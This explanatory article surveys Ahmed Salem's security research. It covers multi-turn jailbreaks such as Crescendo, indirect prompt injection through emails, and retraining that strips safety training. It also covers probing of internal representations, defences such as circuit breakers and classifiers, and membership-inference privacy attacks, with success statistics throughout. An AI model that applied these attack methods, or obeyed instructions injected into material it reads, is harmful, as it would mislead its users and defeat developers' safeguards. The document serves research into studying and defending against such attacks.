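# Ahmed Salem on what privacy attacks and jailbreaks show about the security of language models

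## Ahmed Salem's work and the terms it depends on

Ahmed Salem is a computer security researcher at Microsoft. He studies how people attack machine-learning models (programs that learn their behaviour from data) and how their builders can limit the damage. His early papers are mostly about privacy, meaning what an outsider can find out about the data a model learned from. His more recent papers are largely about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants.

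Three claims appear in Ahmed Salem's work or can be inferred from it. The first is that safety training fails against patient attackers who change their approach. The second is that people who build on language models should so assume that some attacks will succeed. The third is that the older privacy attacks have much in common with attacks on today's language models, though this is partly an inference from reading the papers side by side. All three claims depend on a few terms that people use loosely, and on how researchers count successes, which can make the same attack look weak or nearly unstoppable.

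### Career and publications

Salem earned his doctorate at Saarland University and CISPA, an information-security research centre in Saarbrücken, under Michael Backes. His own site also credits Yang Zhang as an adviser. His thesis, *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models* (Salem, 2022), which he defended on 4 October 2022, divides the life of a model into training, updating and use, and assesses the risks to privacy, security and accountability at each stage. He also worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, in a group he calls Azure Research. Köpf, a frequent co-author, says this group was formerly part of Microsoft Research. Microsoft's *Ahmed Salem* page currently lists him as a Senior Researcher at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which deals with reported flaws in the company's products.

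Salem's publications fall into three strands, and privacy attacks came first. His dblp bibliography page, *Ahmed Salem 0001*, begins in 2018. Its early entries include *ML-Leaks* (2019), on membership inference, or working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Updates-Leak* (2020) is about the information that leaks when a model's owner updates it with new data. Three papers followed in 2023: one on personal information leaking from language models, one that states privacy attacks in a common form as games, and one on estimating differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a trained model reveals. Between 2020 and 2022, Salem and his co-authors also wrote several papers that don't fit neatly into any of the three strands. These are about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model.

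Salem's work on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, dates mainly from 2024. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, a jailbreak spread over several messages. They posted the paper in April 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a way to remove a model's safety behaviour by training it further, and TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt* lists Salem among the six researchers behind it. The same month Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, wrote about implicit memory as a hidden channel in language models.

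The remaining strand of Salem's work is defences for agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for instance by sending an email. In December 2023 he worked on automated testing of prompt injection, and in June 2024 on using a model's internal activity to detect that it has drifted from its task. He was one of nine authors, with Manuel Costa and Boris Köpf, of a May 2025 paper on securing agents. Six of the nine later wrote Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, without him. He also co-wrote Abdelnabi, Fay, Salem and colleagues (2026), *LLMail-Inject*, a collection of attacks from a public contest.

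Nearly all of this is joint work. In dblp's list, which stops in September 2024, the thesis is the only item under Salem's name alone, so a view found in the papers belongs to all of their authors. Salem also co-wrote two articles for a wider audience. Russinovich and Salem (2025) explained their jailbreak in *Crescendo*, published in the USENIX magazine ;login: in July 2025. "The Price of Intelligence", in the magazine ACM Queue, covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination. The challenge is "significant but surmountable", according to the summary on Communications of the ACM's *Ahmed Salem* page.

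A search found no recorded talks in which Salem himself speaks. The guest on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), for example, was his co-author Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. The name is also common. The dblp bibliography lists at least seven researchers called Ahmed Salem, and the ACL Anthology's page under that name includes a paper on survey software that looks like somebody else's.

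### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Calling a system secure means little without one, because a system that is safe from a stranger can still be vulnerable to an employee.

In their threat model for Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues assume an attacker who can only talk to the model as any customer would and see its replies, which security researchers call black-box access. Some other jailbreaks compute their wording from the model's internal numbers, which mostly requires white-box access, meaning a copy of the model to inspect. The companies behind systems such as GPT-4 do not release copies. The retraining method that Microsoft described in February 2026 also requires the attacker to be able to change the model. So a model could resist every attack made through conversation and still fail against someone who has downloaded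 it and can afford to retrain it. Privacy attacks have a different goal from jailbreaks. In membership inference, the attacker wants to learn a fact about the training data and may have no interest in making the model misbehave.

Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests it is able to fulfil. For example, a model needs training to refuse to write a computer virus only if it can write one that works. The training leaves that ability in place but makes the model less likely to produce the virus when someone asks. Russinovich and colleagues describe a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do, and Russinovich and Salem call this "The Gap Between Can and Will".

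Safety alignment is distinct from "alignment" on its own, which often refers much more broadly to the match between an AI system's goals and what people intend. It is also distinct from content filters, the separate programs many products use to check text on its way into or out of the model. A filter can block an answer that safety alignment failed to prevent.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack in response. A static attack is written in advance and replayed unchanged. Static attacks are much easier to test against, because a developer can run the same list on every new version of a model and compare the scores. But a good score may only mean that the developer has fitted the defence to that list. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that existing tests for prompt injection use between 100 and 1,000 examples built from templates, and that defences have overfitted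 to them. Someone who tries something else after a refusal is already slightly adaptive, and someone who has read the paper describing the defence is more so.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input or conversation by which a user gets a model to produce something its safety alignment should make it refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a school chatbot to refuse to write insults. A pupil, the attacker in this case, asks for a rude limerick about the canteen's soup and keeps rewording the request until the chatbot writes one. The developer's rule has failed, but nobody has taken over anyone else's chatbot or read anyone else's messages. Microsoft similarly said that the Crescendo jailbreak posed no direct threat to the privacy of other users or to the security of the AI system. Other people can still suffer if the user does something harmful with the answer.

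In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and a message from a bakery contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the bakery's cakes. The summary then recommends the cakes. The user is the victim, and the attacker never spoke to the assistant. The LLMail-Inject contest worked this way. In Microsoft Security Response Center's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the participant plays an attacker who emails a user, and the user then asks the assistant a question. Researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through a document.

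In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) places prompt injection among older flaws. He writes that telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers ended that in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem when an attacker slips code in among the entries. In each case a machine mistakes data for instructions. A language model can make the same mistake because it takes in its user's request and the bakery's email as one run of text.

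Developers do try to mark the difference. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, an MIT Technology Review article, describes labels that identify whether text came from the model's designers, its own reasoning or an outside source such as a web page. According to the article, most attacks work by making the model mistake who an instruction came from. Many jailbreaks and many injections share this mechanism.

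The distinction matters because the two attacks have different threat models. The instruction in the bakery's email came from a stranger, and the assistant works for the office worker, so a system could refuse to act on anything that arrives by email. In the limerick example, the troublesome request comes from the user the chatbot is meant to serve, so its source doesn't show whether the chatbot should refuse it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, similarly distinguishes attackers who construct inputs to control what an AI system does from attackers who use the system themselves to generate dangerous content.

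### Two ways of counting success

Papers on all these attacks report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. A task is one thing the attacker wants, such as a particular forbidden text. Russinovich and colleagues report both, calling the first the average rate and the second the binary rate.

The difference is large even for a weak attack. Take one that works 10% of the time, and suppose that each try is independent of the others, like a roll of a die. The chance that a single try fails is 0.9. The chance that ten in a row fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. So the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

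1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

An attack with a success chance of p per try succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 10% per try, 22 tries are enough for a 90% chance of success. If a better defence cuts the rate to 1%, the attacker needs about 230 tries. This helps a lot when each try costs money or risks a banned account, but not much when a script can make the tries overnight.

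The more useful figure depends on the attack. Someone who wants one forbidden text from a chatbot needs only one success, so the at-least-once rate describes the danger better, provided the paper states how many tries it allowed. For the bakery's email, the average may be more informative, because a sender who reaches a thousand assistants once each, with a 10% chance of success each time, should expect about a hundred victims.

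Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success, as figures in the Crescendo paper show. To compare Crescendo with older jailbreaks, Russinovich and colleagues ran several of them against GPT-4 on 50 tasks, with ten tries at each. PAIR uses a second language model to keep refining a request, the Contextual Interaction Attack leads up to the request with other questions, and the Many-Shot Jailbreak fills the conversation with examples of bad answers. The last column below is calculated from the formula above, assuming that every try had the average chance of success.

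| Jailbreak, against GPT-4 | Share of tries that succeeded | Tasks with at least one success in ten tries | Same, if all tries were independent and equally likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 99.4% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 98.8% |

The PAIR row amounts to 200 successes in 500 tries, all of them on 38 of the 50 tasks. All ten tries failed on each of the other 12. If every try had a 40% chance of success, all ten tries on a task would fail about six times in a thousand, and most likely every one of the 50 tasks would have at least one success.

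The most likely explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded easily on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so a failed first try suggests that the task is hard and that the next try will probably fail too. In the extreme case, an attack would always work on 40% of tasks and never on the rest, so ten tries would achieve no more than one. The attempts are also related because they all target the same model, and when another language model writes the attacks, it may reuse the same few ideas.

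Uneven difficulty always makes the at-least-once rate lower than the simple formula predicts. Learning can have the opposite effect. An adaptive attacker who learns something useful from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first, so the formula understates the risk. The risk falls again if an operator notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

Both rates also depend on what a researcher counts as a success. In their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the forbidden text, even when a filter then caught it. That is the right choice for measuring safety alignment, because the training has failed once the model writes the text. A company that wants to know whether its product would show the text to a user would count the filtered cases as failed attacks.

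## Whether safety training holds over a conversation

A common way to test safety alignment is to send a model one harmful request at a time and count the refusals. Salem and his co-authors argue that a good score on such a test is poor evidence of how the model will behave partway through a long conversation. They never set out this argument step by step, but readers can piece it together from their papers.

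### The argument

The argument starts from the gap between what a model can do and how likely it is to comply when asked. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, the paper on Microsoft's retraining method, found that a little further training could remove the refusals of 15 open models while largely preserving their other abilities. This suggests that safety training had not erased the harmful abilities, because so little retraining could hardly have restored them.

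The next premise is that whether a language model complies with a request depends on the whole conversation. The model generates each reply from everything in the conversation so far, so earlier messages can change its response to the latest one. Russinovich and Salem write that a model's outputs are "shaped by the entire conversation history".

The last premise is that safety training and testing have mostly covered single messages. In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues wrote that all the jailbreak benchmarks of the time tested single messages. The practical reason they gave is that each message in a conversation depends on the model's previous reply, so nobody can write the whole test in advance.

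If all this is right, a model that refuses every harmful request in a single-message test may still comply in a conversation, and finding out requires testing it in conversations. This doesn't imply that every model fails in conversation, or that safety training could never cover conversations. The last premise is the most likely to go out of date, because developers can start training and testing on conversations at any time.

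### Crescendo's results on the models of 2023 and 2024

In a Crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless-looking questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request, building on the model's own replies. Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages, and tested it on the same 50 tasks as the older jailbreaks. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of attempts succeeded, and 98% of tasks had at least one success in ten tries. The figures for Gemini-Pro were 82.6% and 100%. All of the older jailbreaks did worse on both models, and the best one on Gemini-Pro succeeded in 42.4% of attempts.

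An "attempt" here is an entire conversation, in which the attacking program could withdraw a message that the model refused and send a different one. The 56.2% figure is therefore much higher than the chance that any one message gets through. GPT-4 also judged the results, a second round of GPT-4 checked those judgments, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring responses by hand. All of these models are now old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

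They also don't prove that the conversation itself made the difference. The Contextual Interaction Attack also uses several messages, but its average success rate on GPT-4 was slightly lower than that of PAIR, which uses only one. The Contextual Interaction Attack writes all its messages in one go, while Crescendo bases each message on the model's replies. Adapting to those replies may matter as much as spreading the request over several messages.

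A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of earlier messages. The researchers gave LLaMA-2 70b, an open model whose word probabilities anyone can read, a mild request about swearing. The model complied 36.2% of the time when the request came alone and 99.99% of the time after one related exchange. A further request succeeded 99.9% of the time at the end of the full conversation, but only 17.3% of the time without the first exchange.

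The researchers got these percentages from the first word of the reply, using the probability of "Sure" as the chance of success and the probability of "I", as in "I cannot", as the chance of refusal. This is quick, but a reply can open with "Sure" and then contain nothing objectionable. The experiment also covers only one mild task. When the researchers changed the last message to name the forbidden word more directly, success fell below 1% even with the rest of the conversation in place, so the earlier messages had not switched off the safety training.

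### Two meanings of "shallow"

People often call safety training "shallow", but the word also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with the argument above. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use it for training that mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reply. In their account, the model has learned to open with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening.

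In their tests, Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced its replies to begin with a stock refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the probabilities that the models with and without safety training gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. When they forced the safety-trained models to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

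Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training provides no incentive for alignment to extend past the start of a response. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start by helping and then stop. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it so rarely starts a harmful answer that training has little chance to penalise one. They propose training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which made models more robust to several attacks. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

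The GRP-Obliteration paper refers to the "fragility" of alignment, and Salem doesn't seem to use the word "shallow" in his own work on jailbreaks. Microsoft's post about the paper says that it "is not arguing that today's alignment strategies are ineffective", only that alignment can be more fragile than teams assume once someone retrains the model.

Qi and colleagues study how far into a reply safety training reaches, while Salem and his co-authors study how well it holds up across a conversation. A model whose training is deep in Qi's sense can stop halfway through a harmful answer, but it could still fail in a conversation if it doesn't recognize the answer as harmful.

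The two problems may still be connected. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that a multi-turn attack succeeds by making a compliant opening the natural next step, so the model has already stopped refusing before it writes anything harmful. The paper came from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, and Salem did not work on it. The LLaMA-2 experiment fits their argument because the probability of the reply's first word changed, although Russinovich and colleagues don't draw that connection.

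### What happens inside a model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how a conversation affects the internal representations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Salem is one of the paper's eleven authors.

The model turns each token of text into a list of numbers (4,096 in this model), called a representation, and recalculates it at every layer. A probe is a small separate program that learns to detect some property from these representations. The researchers collected 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with a single request and a reply, and trained a probe to tell from a token's representation which group the token came from. On data held back from training, the probe's accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for a second version with an added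 defence. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so some of the held-back tokens may have come from exchanges that the probe had partly seen, which would make both figures slightly too high.

Next the researchers carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand and kept the final, harmful reply from each. They ran each reply through the model repeatedly, first with only the message that had prompted it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the whole conversation. Because the reply stayed the same, any change in the probe's output had to come from the preceding text.

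As Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns to a conversation, the probe tended to class fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The sharpest drop came with the second turn in four of the five conversations. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the probe classed a considerably larger share of the tokens as harmful. They suggest this may be because no single message in the conversation contains anything openly harmful, so the model's representations stay in the region typical of harmless text and it keeps complying.

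The defence in the second version of the model is called circuit breakers, and it works on the representations directly. Its developers trained the model further so that its representations of harmful text would no longer resemble the original ones, which interrupts a harmful answer and can turn it into gibberish. If r is a representation in the original model and r′ is the matching one in the retrained model, the training tries to minimise

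max(0, cos(r, r′)).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training changes r′ until it is at right angles to r. A separate part of the training keeps the representations of harmless text roughly unchanged.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the developers of circuit breakers had found that the defence cut the success rate of unseen single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the same defence, compared with 64.2% against the original model. The 3.8% and the 54.2% come from different papers, which tested different attacks, so they can be compared only roughly. In the Crescendo test, the automated judge's verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded also sometimes differed from the researchers' own, so the researchers carried out the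 five attacks they studied closely by hand. The probe results suggest a possible reason why the defence lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points. Circuit breakers act on text that the model represents as harmful, and by the end of a Crescendo conversation it mostly represents the reply as harmless.

### Turns or context

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether splitting the conversation into turns matters. They merged it into one long user message, which removed the markers showing which parts the model had written. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the merged version generally still worked as a jailbreak.

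The weakness seems to lie in the context, meaning all the text the model is given, whether it arrives in one message or many. A single-message test could therefore catch the problem if its messages were long enough to hold a whole conversation. Most tests miss it because they use short, blunt requests.

The merged test also casts doubt on part of the 2024 explanation. Russinovich and colleagues proposed that Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to focus on recent text, especially text it wrote itself. The merged version removes any sign that the model wrote any of the text, and this made almost no difference. When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from it, the final reply scored as more harmful on the probe in some conversations and barely different in others. So the content of the earlier replies sometimes matters, apparently regardless of who wrote them. Consistent with this,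 Russinovich and Salem reported in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) that a conversation history made up by the attacker worked against most of the models they tested, though the Llama-2 models resisted it.

The evidence from inside the model is thin, however. It comes from five conversations in two versions of one small model. All five were successful Crescendo attacks, so the study can't show whether the probe would have given different results for failed ones. The probe may also be tracking something other than harm, because it was trained on single-message exchanges, and a reply late in a conversation differs from those in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the difference itself reveals a gap between defences built for single messages and attacks spread over several. That seems right, though it is a weaker claim than that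 the model represents the harmful reply as harmless.

### Newer models

Newer models are much better at refusing known jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety, security and privacy, scores models out of 100 for robustness to jailbreaks. The table compares their scores on one set of fixed prompts with their scores on PAIR, an adaptive attack.

| Model | Fixed jailbreak prompts | PAIR |
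|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.0 |

A model can score 95 or more on fixed prompts and still score very poorly against an attacker who adapts, though the last two rows show that a model can do well on both. The table doesn't show how models hold up over a conversation, because PAIR refines a single request. *ICON* (2026) introduces a newer multi-turn attack and reports success rates above 90% against several models from late 2025, including 97.0% against Claude-4.5. By contrast, Claude-4.5 resisted PAIR well, scoring 96, but the two results come from separate evaluations and aren't directly comparable.

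Other tests of 2026 models had less dramatic results. *ADVERSA* (2026) covers only five conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed in one each. Three of the four failures came in the first round, before the conversation could have had any effect. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first and then complied when the attacker changed strategy.

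*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a larger automated campaign against three Anthropic models. The most effective type of attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These rates are far below Crescendo's 98% success rate against GPT-4, but the tasks and attacks differ, and the campaign counted a success only when at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The paper still describes the models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

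Developers have also started to test conversations, so the premise about testing is weaker than it was in 2024. One of Anthropic's 2026 safety reports has separate sections for single-turn and multi-turn results. Its report on Opus 5 describes a new set of multi-turn tests about elections, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are probably the most useful for the argument, because Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Evidently, one kind of result doesn't always predict the other, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. However, these are all Anthropic's tests of its own models.

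### Defences that cover the conversation

In their July 2025 article, Russinovich and Salem wrote that, to their knowledge, output filters were the only defence against multi-turn jailbreaks. This was slightly too strong, since the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues cites X-Boundary, a defence against these attacks from earlier that year. Researchers have since tried training models on conversations and adding separate programs that read the conversations.

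Ma and colleagues trained a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent before each reply, commit to complying or refusing, and only then answer. During training, the model earns a reward for making the right decision on the last message of a conversation, where the attacker makes the real request. The training data included Crescendo attacks.

Averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. So safety training can be extended to conversations, at least in small models. The results were weaker on a set of attacks written by people, where the safe share reached only 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen. The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate for these rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

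In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used classifiers to filter content. The older system checked the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking material or by having the model answer in code words. The new classifier reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, so it can recognise a coded answer that would look innocent alone.

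Cunningham and colleagues had people attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities instead of two, a gap small enough that luck could explain much of it.

The final version adds checks that use the model's internal representations and take less compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it avoids most of the over-refusal that Ma and colleagues ran into. But Cunningham and colleagues tested it only on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report in a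 footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

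## What privacy attacks have in common with attacks on language models

The attackers in Salem's privacy papers, like the attacker in Crescendo, often have no more access than an ordinary customer. The privacy papers don't discuss jailbreaks, so most of the comparison between the two kinds of attack is an inference.

### Membership inference as a game

Membership inference can do harm even when the attacker already has a person's record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

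Researchers used to define the attack in many slightly different ways. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, put the definitions into a common form borrowed from cryptography, as a game between an attacker and a "challenger" who runs the experiment. The basic version goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
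2. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or draw a fresh one from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record and the model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, so researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The advantage is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) minus the share of fresh records that the attacker wrongly calls training records (the false-positive rate). If those rates are 60% and 40%, the advantage is 0.2.

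An average like this can hide a high risk to a few people. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of the training records with certainty and never flags anything else. Its advantage is only 0.01, but it completely exposes the people behind those records. Salem and colleagues therefore distinguish games with a randomly drawn record, which measure the average risk, from games in which the attacker chooses the record, which measure the worst case. Many researchers also report how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of the fresh ones.

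### Three attackers who know less and less

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photos into categories and give a confidence value for each category. A classifier is usually more confident about examples it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues had already exploited this by training several "shadow models" to imitate the target. They knew which records they had used to train the shadow models, so they could learn what confidence values for training records look like and search for the same pattern in the target's output. Their attack assumed that the attacker knew the target's structure and, in most tests, had data from the same source as the target's training data.

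Salem and colleagues removed these assumptions step by step. They began with an attacker who has similar data but trains only one shadow model. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, this attack had a precision of 0.95 (95% of the records it flagged were training records) and a recall of 0.95 (it found 95% of the training records). The older attack, with ten shadow models, scored 0.95 and 0.94. In a test on shopping records, the attacker did nearly as well without knowing what type of model the target was.

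In the next experiment, the attacker had no data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and still reached 0.94 precision and 0.93 recall against the CIFAR-100 image classifier. The attack can work across such different data because it uses only the target's three highest confidence values, which can follow much the same pattern for text and images. It failed for some other pairs of datasets, where the patterns didn't match.

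The last attacker trains no model and only checks whether the target's highest confidence value is above a threshold. This attack was only slightly worse than the others overall, though it did badly on some datasets.

These results depended heavily on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. On a dataset where the difference was only two points, the attack did little better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 classifier got only 22% of new images right, so the most striking figures come from a model few companies would want to use. But the attack also reached 0.90 precision and 0.89 recall on shopping records against a model trained through Google's commercial service.

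Both defences they tried reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off random connections in the model during training, and model stacking combines three models that learned from separate parts of the data. On CIFAR-100, dropout cut the attack's precision and recall to 0.61 and 0.60, which amounts to lowering the advantage from about 0.90 to 0.22, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only one percentage point. Stacking helped on the newsgroup posts, where dropout didn't, but it lowered accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets.

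### A limit on what one record can reveal

Dropout and stacking come with no guarantee that a better attack won't defeat them. Differential privacy does provide one. It requires training to involve enough randomness that swapping one record for another barely changes the odds of any result. In its pure form, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

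P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′).

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, and smaller values give more privacy. A common looser version also allows a small extra probability, δ.

The limit on membership inference follows from this definition. Suppose that all the other records are fixed and the attacker has to say whether one particular record was in the training set. Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The attacker's answer depends on the trained model, so the definition applies to the answer too. For the answer "yes" it gives t ≤ e^ε × f, and for "no" it gives 1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − t). The largest advantage that satisfies both is

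t − f = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 1 this is (e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.46. An attacker at that limit would correctly identify 73% of training records and wrongly flag 27% of fresh ones. No attack, existing or future, can do better. Salem and colleagues give a more general bound that includes δ, and credit it to Humphries and colleagues, who proved it in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020).

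The bound is weak when ε is large. At ε = 0.1 the largest possible advantage is 0.05, but at ε = 8 it is 0.9993, which rules out almost nothing. The bound can also fail to protect people whose records are related. If whole families join a medical study together, an attacker who detects three members of a family can guess that the fourth joined too.

### Personal information in language models

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues tested how well differential privacy protects names and other personal details. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which means they trained them further on smaller datasets. These datasets were cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and online reviews of healthcare providers.

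Lukas and colleagues then tried three attacks that use only the model's probabilities for the next word. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the data and has the model generate a lot of text, hoping that it contains real personal details. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a name blanked out and tries to fill in the name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. They excluded details that GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning, so as not to attribute those to the fine-tuning.

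The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases. They compared the undefended model with one trained under differential privacy at ε = 8 and one trained on text from which software had removed personal details ("scrubbing"). The last row is AUC, the chance that a membership attack ranks a random training sentence above a random sentence the model wasn't trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

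| Measure | Undefended | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Differential privacy made the membership attack no better than guessing and made the other attacks far less effective. But about 3% of the personal details still leaked, and the attacker with a list of candidates was right about eight times as often as with random guessing.

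Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record, and the contributor may not be the person the record is about. If ten coworkers email each other about Jane's illness, removing any one email hardly changes what the model learns, so a model can be trained with differential privacy and still reveal that Jane is ill. Their results fit this explanation, since details that appeared only once in the training data sometimes leaked from undefended models but never from the differentially private ones.

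The near-zero leakage figures for scrubbing are probably too low. The researchers used the same software to remove personal details and to look for leaks, so it would probably miss the same details both times. Both defences also made the model worse at predicting new text.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

Both kinds of attack can succeed with little knowledge of the target. Salem and colleagues state this for membership inference in *ML-Leaks*, which set out to relax assumptions about the attacker. Jailbreaks seem to follow the same pattern, since some require a copy of the model to inspect but Crescendo requires only a conversation, though this parallel is an inference. More knowledge can still help the attacker. In the personal-information study, a list of candidates raised the attacker's accuracy from 18% to 70%.

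Both kinds of attack also exploit a failure to generalise, though treating the two failures as the same problem is a fairly loose inference. *ML-Leaks* attributes membership inference to overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a gap between defences built for single messages and attacks spread over a conversation. Membership inference works because a model has learned its training examples too closely, while a multi-turn jailbreak works because safety training hasn't generalised far enough. Dropout might help with overfitting, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model refuse more reliably in conversation.

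The best-supported similarity between privacy attacks and attacks on language models is that defences against both need testing against adaptive attackers. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem and colleagues assumed that an attacker using a shadow model knew the defence and applied it when training that model. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) states the general rule that the attacker should move last, already knowing the defence.

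Researchers often ignored the rule. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that many tests of privacy defences used weak attacks or failed to adapt them to the defence. It compares this to well-known mistakes in testing whether models withstand manipulated inputs, so other researchers have stated part of the link between privacy and security testing. The comparison needs little change to cover jailbreaks, and tests of prompt-injection defences have the same problem.

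### The main difference

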